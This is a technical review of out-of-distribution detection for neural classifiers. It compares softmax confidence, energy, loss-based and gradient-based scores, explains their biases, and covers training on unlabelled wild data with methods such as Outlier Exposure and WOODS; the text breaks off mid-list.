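# Training-loss gaps and softmax confidence as ways to detect out-of-distribution data

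## What are a confidence score and a loss score?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. It matters most for classifiers, which learn a fixed list of classes from labelled examples and then assign every input to one of them, even inputs that belong to none. A detector works alongside the classifier and computes a number, or score, for each input. If the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, the system rejects the input or hands it to a person. Researchers have invented many such scores, and the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) supports 40 methods. The simplest scores, called confidence scores, come directly from a trained classifier's outputs. A loss score is the error that training tries to reduce, measured on a single input against some target answer.

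In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used 14,427 photographed cases of skin disease from clinics in California and Hawaii. The classifier learned the 26 conditions that had at least 100 cases each. The other 199 conditions were too rare to learn individually, and some had only one case, but together they accounted for 3,130 cases, more than a fifth of the total. The classifier labels a case of any of these 199 conditions as one of the 26 unless something flags it.

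Photographs of the 26 common conditions are in-distribution (ID) data, or inliers, because they come from the distribution that the classifier learned to handle. Inputs from any other distribution are OOD data, or outliers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when a clinic buys another camera. Most work on OOD detection is about new classes, because a good classifier should be able to handle images from the new camera.

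The rare skin conditions are also near outliers, meaning outliers that closely resemble the known classes. In *OpenOOD* (2022), near outliers differ from the inliers only in their classes, while far outliers also come from a visibly different domain. A standard near pair is CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs from the same source with different classes. Near outliers are generally harder to detect, and most test sets in the literature are far ones, according to *OpenOOD v1.5*. But human judgement of "near" is only a rough guide to difficulty. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested detectors on a classifier of apple-leaf diseases and expected flowers to be much harder to reject than cars, but for most methods they were about equally hard.

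### Softmax, MSP and energy

For each input x, the last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K real numbers, the logits z_1, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training compares these probabilities with the correct class y through the cross-entropy loss:

L(x, y) = −log p_y

The loss is 0 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the labelled examples.

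The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the p_k. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced it as a detection score, and it has been the standard point of comparison since. In a three-class classifier, logits of (4, 1, 0) have exponentials 54.6, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the MSP is 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.936. Logits of (1, 0.8, 0.5) have exponentials 2.72, 2.23 and 1.65, so the MSP is 0.412. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 accepts the first input and rejects the second.

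A detection score only has to put inputs in the right order, so a score of 0.936 doesn't mean there is a 94% chance that the input is familiar. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. The MSP still separated noise from digits fairly well, because real digits tended to get even higher values.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different score from the same logits, the free energy:

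E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

(Their general version includes a temperature parameter, which equals 1 here.) Low energy marks an input as familiar, high energy as unfamiliar. Energy keeps something that softmax throws away, namely the overall size of the logits. Subtract 2 from every logit of the first example and the probabilities stay exactly the same, while the energy moves a good part of the way towards that of the uncertain input:

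| Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | −4.07 |
| (2, −1, −2) | 0.936 | −2.07 |
| (1, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.412 | −1.89 |

Liu and colleagues show the same effect with a real pair of images. Their classifier had learned CIFAR-10, and it gave one of its own test images an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They also derive the exact relation between the two scores:

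log MSP = E(x) + z_max

where z_max is the largest logit. Inliers tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, so in the sum the two signals partly cancel. Both scores are still confidence scores, since both need nothing beyond the outputs of one trained classifier.

### AUROC and FPR95

Nearly every paper reports two measures of detection quality. *In or Out?* (2023) defines one of them, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), as the probability that a random inlier gets a higher score than a random outlier, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the skin classifier, MSP reached an AUROC of 0.721, so the rare condition got the higher confidence in more than a quarter of the inlier-outlier pairs.

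AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a system in use has only one. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) measures performance at a single threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats inliers as the positive class. The threshold is set to accept 95% of inliers, and FPR95 is the share of outliers that are also accepted, so a lower value is better.

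FPR95 has two definitions. In this report, it means the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of inliers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) makes outliers the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of inliers that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers that cite one another switch between the two definitions without explanation. The switch does not affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves the ranking probability unchanged, but it can change FPR95 enormously. Suppose 94% of inliers score above every outlier and the other 6% score below every outlier. To accept 95% of inliers, the threshold must drop into the bottom group, below every outlier, so FPR95 is 100% under the first definition. Under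 the second it is 6%, because catching 95% of outliers means rejecting only the bottom group of inliers. The AUROC is 0.94 under both.

For the skin classifier with MSP, the false positive rate was 81.3% at a 95% true positive rate. A threshold that correctly classified 95% of the positive group, whether that was the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution data, misclassified about four in five examples from the other group.

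Which of two scores is better can also depend on the measure, so a claim that one score beats another needs to name the measure used. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on the CIFAR-10 classifier and used house numbers as the outliers, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC got slightly worse, from 0.919 to 0.910.

### Wild data

A confidence score needs no outliers at all. But a deployed classifier receives a steady stream of unlabelled inputs, and some of them are exactly the outliers one would like to catch. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, call this stream wild data and model it as a mixture:

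P_wild = (1−π) P_in + π P_out

Each sample in the pool comes from the outlier distribution P_out with probability π and from the inlier distribution P_in otherwise. The outlier share π is above 0 and at most 1. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) had already used a similar mixture to detect near outliers in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*. Such a pool is attractive because it takes almost no effort to collect and contains the outliers that actually occur, whereas a hand-picked set may resemble none of them.

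If a clinic's patients matched the skin dataset, its pool would have π of about 0.22. Shah built a pool for the apple-leaf classifier from 1,505 leaf photographs and 1,600 images of unrelated things, which gives π of about 0.52, and then discarded all the labels. An experimenter who mixes a pool knows π and which samples are out-of-distribution, but someone who collects a pool in deployment normally knows neither.

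### What target can a loss use when an input has no label?

Cross-entropy depends on both the input and a target y, but wild data comes without y. For the logits (4, 1, 0), the loss is 0.066 if the target is the first class, 3.066 if it is the second and 4.066 if it is the third. The loss of an unlabelled input is therefore undefined until someone specifies a target. The target could be the model's own prediction, the input itself, or a label that the experimenter assigns.

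The obvious choice is the model's own prediction. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, so its probability is the MSP, and

L(x, predicted class) = −log (max_k p_k) = −log MSP

The two example inputs have losses of 0.066 and 0.886. Because −log decreases as its argument increases, one input has a higher loss than another exactly when it has a lower MSP. Both scores therefore give the same confidence ranking, and so the same AUROC and FPR95. Each threshold on MSP also has an equivalent threshold on the loss that produces the same detection errors. For example, 0.7 on MSP is equivalent to 0.357 on the loss.

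Using the whole predicted distribution as the target, instead of only the top class, does not help much. Cross-entropy then becomes the entropy of the prediction, which can rank some inputs differently from MSP when there are more than two classes but still depends only on the softmax probabilities.

The identity holds for the value of the loss but not for its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the loss. In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) use this gradient to score samples. They train a classifier on labelled inliers and compute the gradient of the loss against the predicted class for every wild sample. From each gradient they subtract the average gradient of the labelled inliers. They then find the direction along which the wild gradients spread most, and score each sample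 by its squared projection onto that direction. Two inputs with the same MSP can have quite different gradients, because the gradient also depends on the network's internal features, so the method uses information that MSP doesn't capture even though it starts from the own-prediction loss.

The input itself can also be the target. A network that compresses an image and then tries to reproduce it has a reconstruction error, which needs no label, and a network that learned only inliers should reproduce outliers badly. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a form of this in the same 2016 paper. They attached a decoder to their digit classifier, and a further network turned the squared difference between input and reconstruction into a score. Average AUROC rose from 93% to 100%, but the gain cannot be credited to reconstruction alone, because the further network had also trained on blurred, rotated and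 noisy digits as examples of abnormal input. Similarly, a generative model assigns a likelihood p(x) to the whole input, so its loss is −log p(x). Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found such likelihoods unreliable for detection. Both methods need a model of the inputs, which an ordinary classifier does not contain.

The remaining candidate is a label that the experimenter assigns. In *LoD*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) add an extra class K+1 to the K known classes and label every wild sample with it, which is correct for the outliers and wrong for the inliers. Because this label does not depend on what the network predicts, the loss can rank the samples differently from MSP.

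Geng and colleagues change the training as well as the target. Their network trains on the same samples whose losses they record, so each loss reflects how easily the network could fit that sample along with all the others. The outputs of a classifier that finished training before the sample arrived cannot contain this information. A loss score can add information to confidence in two ways, through its target or through training on the samples it scores. If a paper reports that a loss beats MSP, at least one of these must contribute to the improvement.

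### Scoring a pool and scoring a new input

Training on the scored samples limits which samples can be scored. Yang and colleagues distinguish transductive methods, which have all the observations in hand and pick out the odd ones, from inductive methods, which learn first and then judge inputs that arrive later. MSP is inductive because it can score any new photograph with one pass through the network. A loss recorded during training exists only for the samples in the pool, so the next patient's photograph would not have one.

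One could also run the new photograph through the trained network and compute its loss against class K+1. That loss is −log p_(K+1), so it contains the same information as the probability of the extra class. It may still be a better score than MSP, but any advantage would come from the trained weights and not from the individual sample's training history.

Geng and colleagues instead work in two stages. They use the recorded losses to pick likely outliers out of the pool, then train a second model to tell those from the labelled inliers. The second model scores new inputs. Du and colleagues use the same two stages, with their gradient score in the first. An error rate for the first stage measures how well the method picks outliers from the pool, so only the second stage's FPR95 is comparable with the FPR95 of MSP on new inputs.

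The second stage also depends on whether the outliers at test time resemble those in the pool. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call the setting stationary if the two come from the same distribution and non-stationary if they do not. Shah tested the non-stationary setting, which is harder. The outliers in the pool were a mixed collection of unrelated images, and those at test time were cars, textures and flowers.

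## Why does softmax confidence inherit the classifier's biases?

A classifier trained only on inliers tends to assign outliers to the classes it was trained on, a tendency called model bias. Softmax confidence can't correct this bias because it is computed from the same outputs as the prediction. If a vehicle classifier labels a dog as a truck, its confidence measures how much more the dog resembled a truck than a car. The bias has several causes, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

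### Softmax has no room for "none of these"

Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the K known classes, so nothing remains for the possibility that the input belongs to none of them. Its outputs are probabilities under a condition. P(y | x, in) is the probability of class y given the input x and given that x is in-distribution. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, write the unconditional probability as a product:

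P(y | x) = P(y | x, in) · P(in | x)

A detector needs the probability that an input belongs to any of the known classes, but ordinary training estimates only the probability of each class given that the input belongs to one of them. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a photograph of a fox. Judging from the photograph, there is a 2% chance that the animal is a cat or a dog, and if it is one of them, a dog is nine times as likely as a cat. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.9, but the probability that the picture shows a dog is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018.

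*Generalized ODIN* (2020) tries to recover the missing factor, P(in | x), by building each logit as a quotient whose divisor is meant to represent it. This is an assumption about the network's structure. A limitation stated in the paper is that there is no principled way to learn the factor without outliers.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Label uncertainty is doubt about which known class is right, and OOD uncertainty is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A confidence score measures label uncertainty, so it detects OOD inputs only where the two are correlated.

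Logit-based scores can fail to distinguish outliers from inliers that have good reason for high label uncertainty. ImageNet-1K sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, but many of the photographs show things from more than one class. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these multi-label images, then tested whether the scores could separate them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000. Across five networks, including a very large one with internet-scale pre-training, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

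That comparison is harsh because it sets the most ambiguous inliers against near outliers, so 0.6 doesn't represent typical performance. But ambiguous inliers matter for any detector with a threshold. To accept 95% of inliers, a detector needs a threshold low enough to accept most of the ambiguous ones, and it then also accepts every outlier that scores above that threshold.

The opposite mismatch occurs when an outlier has low label uncertainty. Textures is a collection of surface patterns, with categories such as "Striped". Li and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier's confidence on these images looked the same as its confidence on ImageNet photographs. MSP, the largest logit, entropy and energy all did about as well as chance at telling the two apart. They then measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models on three outlier sets: ImageNet-OOD, Textures and the nature photographs of iNaturalist.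 MSP averaged 66.5%, meaning that about two in three outliers passed as familiar at the FPR95 threshold, and the other three scores each averaged above 60%.

The exponential in softmax makes the problem worse, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted when they proposed MSP. With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 4 gives 0.98. An outlier gets roughly equal probabilities only if its logits are nearly equal, and there is no reason to expect them to be.

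Ensembles measure a model's uncertainty by training several networks and treating their disagreement as a warning, and Bayesian methods do something similar with a distribution over weights. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement, like softmax confidence, is about class labels, and that it shrinks as labelled inliers are added, even though the outliers are just as different from them as before. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian last layer that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, its outlier detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary single model. The demonstration is small, and disagreement may still be useful when labelled data is scarce.

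### The background cancels

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) derives what softmax confidence can and cannot detect. It splits an input x into label-relevant features s and background features b. For a classifier that decides whether a film review is positive, s contains words of praise and criticism, and b contains words like "movie", which would be "book" in a book review.

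Assume that the background has the same distribution in every class, so p(b | y) = p(b), and that s and b are independent within each class. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

p(y | x) = p(b | y) p(s | y) p(y) / p(x)

p(y | x) = p(b) p(s | y) p(y) / p(x)

Neither p(b) nor p(x) depends on the class, so p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) p(y). Scaling the results to sum to 1 over the known classes gives

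p(y | x) = p(s | y) p(y) / Σ_k p(s | k) p(k)

Softmax confidence does not depend on a text's background features, such as the subject of a review. A review with familiar words of praise therefore gets the same confidence whether it is about a film, a book or a dishwasher.

The last step also removes the absolute size of p(s | y). With two equally frequent classes, likelihoods of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ give a confidence of 0.99, and so do likelihoods of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹. Neither class would normally produce the second input's features, but the confidence depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. An outlier from a new class therefore gets low confidence only if its features happen to fit the known classes about equally badly.

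The derivation uses the true probabilities, so better training cannot make softmax confidence sensitive to background features. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* illustrates this with an artificial two-class problem whose exact probabilities are known. The best possible classifier gives the background features a weight of zero, so moving the outliers further away along those features did not improve confidence-based detection.

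Real data violates the assumptions to some degree. If a background is more common in one class than in another, it is evidence about the label and does not cancel. A new background can then change the confidence, but it may raise it as easily as lower it.

One of Li and colleagues' experiments comes close to the pure case. They used a BART language model trained on Multi-NLI, whose examples are pairs of sentences labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. The outliers came from SNLI, which has the same three labels but takes its sentences from image captions. All four logit-based scores had an FPR95 between 0.950 and 0.957. Random numbers would give 0.95, so at this threshold the scores didn't help tell the sources apart. When the outliers came from QNLI, a dataset adapted from questions about Wikipedia, FPR95 was 0.826 to 0.884 in the results table but above 0.92 in the main text.

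Whether the SNLI result counts as a failure depends on what the detector is for. As with the clinic's new camera, the labels still apply to the new sentences, so most users would want the classifier to keep working. Designers also build networks and choose training data to keep predictions constant under such changes, as Li and colleagues note, so confidence that ignores the background is partly a sign that this work succeeded.

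### The class prior stays

The prior p(y) does not cancel. A classifier learns it from how often each class occurs in the training data. Suppose that 90% of the training images show class A and 10% show class B, and that an outlier has features that are equally likely under both, with likelihood q. Then

p(A | x) = 0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1q) = 0.9

The image contains no evidence for A over B, but its MSP is 0.9. With balanced classes, the MSP would be 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes.

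The same bias lowers confidence on inliers from rare classes. For example, an image of B may have features that are nine times as likely under B as under A. Its probability for B is then 0.1 × 9 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9) = 0.5, the lowest confidence possible with two classes. The image is a fairly clear example of a known class, but it scores well below the outlier, so no threshold can accept the image and reject the outlier.

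Liu, Fu and colleagues found both errors in practice. They used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, and looked at the mistakes of three detectors, one of them based on energy. The inliers the detectors rejected tended to come from rare classes, while the classifier tended to assign the outliers they accepted to common classes.

A simple correction divides each probability by the class prior and rescales. In the example, 0.9 / 0.9 and 0.1 / 0.1 are equal, so the outlier's confidence drops to 0.5. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* that several detection scores are based on the assumption that an outlier is equally likely to land in each known class, which fails when the training classes are unbalanced. One of their remedies, which needs no retraining,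 reweights the scores by how similar the softmax output is to the class prior, and they report better detection with it. This similarity is informative because an output that matches the prior, like the outlier's (0.9, 0.1) in the example, means that the features added nothing.

Liu, Fu and colleagues correct the probability of being in-distribution instead. Their corrected value is β(x) · P(in | x), with

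β(x) = Σ_y γ_y(x) · P(y | x, in) / P(y)

Here γ_y(x) accounts for differences in an input's likelihood between balanced and unbalanced data. When the classes are balanced, it equals 1/K and β is 1. If γ stays at 1/2 in the two-class example, an input with probability 0.9 for the rare class B gets β ≈ 4.56 and is much more likely to pass, while an input with probability 0.99 for the common class A gets β = 0.6 and is less likely to pass. Since a factor like 4.56 can push a probability above 1, the method learns γ during training and penalises values above 1.

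This improved detection on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But the method trains an explicit inlier-outlier detector, and on the CIFAR sets it used a separate collection of images as training outliers, so it doesn't help someone who has only labelled inliers. Correcting for the prior also leaves any other bias in place. A cat-and-dog classifier with perfectly balanced classes would still give the fox a confidence of 0.9.

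### Confidence can grow with distance

In the most common kind of network, built from linear layers and the ReLU function, max(0, t), softmax confidence rises as inputs get further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this.

Such a network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves outwards in a straight line, and because there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on each logit has the form

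z_k = α v_k + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed numbers for class k. If the two largest slopes are 2 and 1.5 and the constants are 0, the logits differ by 0.5α. With two classes, confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. The theorem says that for almost every direction the confidence in some class tends to 1. The only condition is that no two classes have identical linear weights in a region, which would hardly ever happen in a normally trained network.

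Dividing all logits by a temperature, a popular adjustment to softmax, only delays the effect, and with a temperature of 10 the example still reaches 0.99995 at α = 200. Energy has the same problem. Far out along the line, it is roughly minus the largest logit, so if that logit keeps rising, energy keeps falling and the input looks more and more familiar. Liu and colleagues present energy as less prone to overconfidence than softmax, which may well be right for ordinary images.

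Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits converge and confidence approaches 1/K. A classifier therefore need not be confident far from its training data, and ReLU networks are confident there because of their architecture.

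It is less clear how much this explains about photographs. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be multiplied by 200, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem shows that nothing in the architecture lowers confidence away from the training data, but not that a picture of a rare skin disease will get a high confidence score.

One remedy is to make half of each training batch noise images and add a loss term that penalises confidence on them. A stronger version searches near each noise image for the point where the classifier is most confident and penalises confidence there. In experiments, confidence fell on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

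### Features that training never needed

Softmax can ignore information that distinguishes an outlier even when the network computes it. Often the network does not compute it at all, because training rewards features that tell the known classes apart, and a feature that would only help to recognise something else may never develop.

Li and colleagues trained a network to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features in the network's last feature layer overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class centre, separated dogs from the inliers with an AUROC of 0.537. Logits are computed from the same features, so confidence scores can't separate inputs whose features coincide either.

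An airplane-cat-truck classifier can ignore the features that distinguish dogs from cats, because they don't help it choose among its three labels. In the derivation above, these features are background.

A second experiment used a small network trained only on images of automobiles and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence on the dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on real trucks. Any threshold that accepts the trucks also accepts the dogs. The pictures are clearly of dogs, so label errors don't explain the result.

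These are toy problems with two or three classes, and a network that has to tell 1,000 classes apart needs far richer features. To find out what such networks retain, Li and colleagues took the features of four ImageNet classifiers and trained a linear classifier on them to separate inliers from outliers, using the true labels, which a real detector would not have. Even with this advantage, the linear classifier could not separate the groups cleanly on the harder outlier sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might extract more from the same features. But a logit is itself a linear function of the last-layer features, so the result suggests that scores built on logits will also struggle on these sets.

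Even when the useful features exist, we can't identify them from inliers alone, because the right choice depends on the outliers. Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that worked best for a given outlier set, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

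Wrong training labels damage the features further. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels randomly replaced. The noisy labels distorted the clusters that the classes normally form, and a detector based on distance to the nearest training examples accepted more outliers. Standard methods for noisy labels did not help much, because they mainly repair the output probabilities and leave the features as they are.

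### How well does confidence work anyway?

Softmax confidence can still be useful despite its biases. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) sorted the logits of many images by size. Inliers typically had one high logit and low values elsewhere, while outliers had a flatter profile, so label uncertainty is higher for outliers on average. Even Li and colleagues describe MSP as simple, popular and still highly competitive with newer methods.

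Ordinary classifier training, which uses cross-entropy loss, also compares well with the alternatives. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained the same network with four losses and paired each with a suitable detection score. Cross-entropy, scored by the entropy of the softmax output, was the most consistent. It had the best AUROC with 200 ImageNet classes, 0.835 on near outliers and 0.912 on far ones, but two of the other losses were slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. The study covers only one architecture and does not report FPR95.

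Newer scores get more out of the same logits. Liang and colleagues propose LogitGap, the average distance between the largest logit and all the others. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest,

LogitGap(x) = (1 / (K−1)) Σ_{j=2..K} (z_1 − z_j)

LogitGap is the average difference between the largest logit and each of the others, so for logits of (4, 1, 0) it is (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5. Logits of (4, 1.31, −10) have the same MSP, 0.936, but a LogitGap of about 8.3. MSP depends almost entirely on the closest competitor because the exponential makes the lower logits negligible, whereas LogitGap counts them all equally. When there are many classes, the lowest logits are mostly noise, so in practice the score uses only the top N. Liang and colleagues set N to 20% of the classes or tune it with at most 100 inliers and some artificial outliers.

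They compared the scores on a network trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over six outlier sets:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.17% | 0.898 |
| Largest logit | 48.23% | 0.899 |
| Energy | 48.25% | 0.900 |
| LogitGap | 34.91% | 0.906 |

LogitGap is best on both measures, though by a small margin. The old baseline, MSP, does clearly better than energy on FPR95, whereas Liu and colleagues found energy ahead of MSP by 18 percentage points on average with a different CIFAR-10 network. Which logit score works best evidently depends a good deal on the network.

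The second test used CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written class names. With ImageNet as the inliers, the average FPR95 was 78.83% for the CLIP equivalent of MSP and 75.18% for LogitGap. Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap can't do worse than this equivalent, but only for softmax temperatures above 2(K−1). With 1,000 classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998, which makes the softmax output almost flat, so the proof has little relevance to MSP as people normally use it. LogitGap also still measures how clearly one known class stands out, so a dog that produces the same logits as a truck gets the same score as the truck.

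Larger models help more. In Li and colleagues' results for MSP on ImageNet-OOD, FPR95 falls from 83.2% for ResNet-18, the smallest network, to 56.2% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest. On Textures it falls from 71.0% to 48.0%. A model trained on more varied data is more likely to learn the features that a narrow task would leave out. But part of such gains can come from familiarity with the test outliers. Some of the best models in a wider comparison of 54 were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Size also has limits, since even the oracle with the true answers stayed below an AUROC of 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD for the largest model.

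Some bad results come from flawed benchmarks. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The supposed outliers were memos, a class the model had trained on, so the detector had correctly ranked them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC for memos was 0.911.

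The detector in that case measured how a network's features react to disturbances, so the episode is not direct evidence in favor of softmax confidence. It is a reason to check any near-outlier result below 0.5 before blaming the score, but it doesn't explain the weak results in general. Balachandran tested 24 standard pairs of inlier and outlier datasets for the same mistake, and the test flagged only one, a pair that is simply hard. *In or Out?* found another kind of error in some popular outlier sets for ImageNet, which contain many images of ImageNet classes. It offered a hand-cleaned replacement called NINCO, on which the CLIP version of MSP still had an FPR95 of 79.67%.

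Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments also include a network trained partly on outlier images. Its average FPR95 was 14.90%, compared with 37.17% for MSP on the ordinary network. This improvement is about ten times as large as the one from switching to LogitGap. It was much larger on Tiny ImageNet, where FPR95 fell from 43.25% to 2.50%, than on the near outliers of CIFAR-100, where it fell from 53.10% to 35.84%.

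## Does adding unlabelled data remove the bias?

The network with an FPR95 of 14.90% had learned from outlier images already separated from the inliers. Wild data mixes the two, so a method that trains on it must also deal with the inliers. Some methods train on the whole pool and try to limit the errors this causes on inliers. Others first pick out likely outliers and train only on those. Either approach usually detects far more outliers than plain softmax confidence. But the filters rely on a classifier that has only seen inliers, so its bias can affect which outliers they find.

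### Training a network to be unsure

Outlier Exposure, the method from the 2018 paper *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, adds a second term to the classifier's training loss:

L = L_CE(labelled inliers) + α · KL(u ‖ p)

Here p is the softmax output for an extra image, u is the uniform distribution (1/K, …, 1/K), and α is the weight of the new term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the output is uniform and grows as the output concentrates on one class. The penalty is 1.30 for the logits (4, 1, 0) and 0.02 for (1, 0.8, 0.5).

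The penalty acts most strongly on outliers that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − u, which for two classes has length 0.69 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.14 at a confidence of 0.6.

Energy training, which Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed along with their energy score, raises the free energy of the extra images instead of flattening their class probabilities. Energy depends on the overall size of the logits, so the network can give a school bus high energy, which marks it as unfamiliar, and still assign "truck" a higher probability than "cat".

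Outlier Exposure removes that preference. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that uniform targets shrink the difference between every pair of logits, an effect it calls over-softening. For example, a training step that subtracts p − u (the softmax probabilities minus the uniform target) from the logits (4, 1, 0) gives about (3.40, 1.29, 0.32), so the top class's lead over the second falls from 3 to 2.11. In the paper's example with cats, dogs and trucks as known classes, school buses ended up closer to the cats than to the trucks.

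Some shrinkage is the purpose of the method, since it lowers confidence on outliers. Wan and colleagues argue that uniform targets take it too far, and they replace them with the network's own prediction, softened by a temperature T:

q = softmax(z / T)

With T = 2, the same training step reduces the lead only to 2.68. Their method learns T during training and adds a loss term that pulls the softened targets towards uniform. Compared with Outlier Exposure, it lowered FPR95 by about 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the reduction was 9.11 points for far outliers but only 0.64 for near ones. The theory compares upper bounds on the separation between inliers and outliers, which cannot show that the actual separation improves, so the evidence for the method comes from these experiments.

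### What happens to the inliers in a mixed pool

Outlier Exposure assumes that every extra image is an outlier. If the pool contains both outliers and in-distribution images, training can push the network to classify one photograph of a truck as "truck" and to give a low-confidence prediction for another.

The best compromise is easy to calculate. Suppose the labelled inliers and the inliers in the pool come from the same distribution, and no outlier looks like them. The labelled term then has weight 1 for such an image and the uniform term has weight w = α(1−π). For an image that clearly belongs to one class, the loss is lowest when the probability of that class is

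p_y = (1 + w/K) / (1 + w)

With 10 classes, α = 0.5 and an outlier share of 0.1, w is 0.45 and p_y is 0.72. A pool of pure outliers would leave p_y at 1. Outliers should get 0.1 in both cases, so the gap between a clear inlier and an outlier shrinks from 0.90 to 0.62. An ambiguous inlier's confidence drops from 0.40 to 0.31. Inliers still rank above outliers in this ideal case, but a real network makes errors, and smaller errors can now change the ranking.

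Du and colleagues trained several methods on the same mixed pools, with CIFAR-100 images as the inliers and photographs of places from Places365 as the outliers. The table gives FPR95 for three of these methods. The third, WOODS, is designed for mixed pools.

| Outlier share π | Outlier Exposure | Energy training | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63.63% | 56.18% | 32.71% |
| 0.1 | 60.24% | 54.67% | 29.58% |
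| 0.5 | 40.21% | 34.82% | 21.87% |
| 0.9 | 19.78% | 17.52% | 11.34% |

MSP had an FPR95 of 82.84% on these outliers, so even a pool that is 95% inliers helps. Outlier Exposure improves greatly as π rises, but a higher π means both fewer inliers in the pool and more outliers to learn from, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Comparisons within a row are more reliable because all three methods had the same data. At π = 0.1, WOODS mistakes about half as many outliers for inliers as Outlier Exposure does. It also classified inliers more accurately (75.22% against 71.65%).

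### How WOODS protects the inliers

WOODS (Wild OOD detection sans-Supervision) is the method that Katz-Samuels and colleagues proposed when they introduced the wild-data setting. It trains a detector and a classifier together. The detector should accept as little of the pool as possible, subject to two limits:

1. It may reject at most a fraction a of the labelled inliers.
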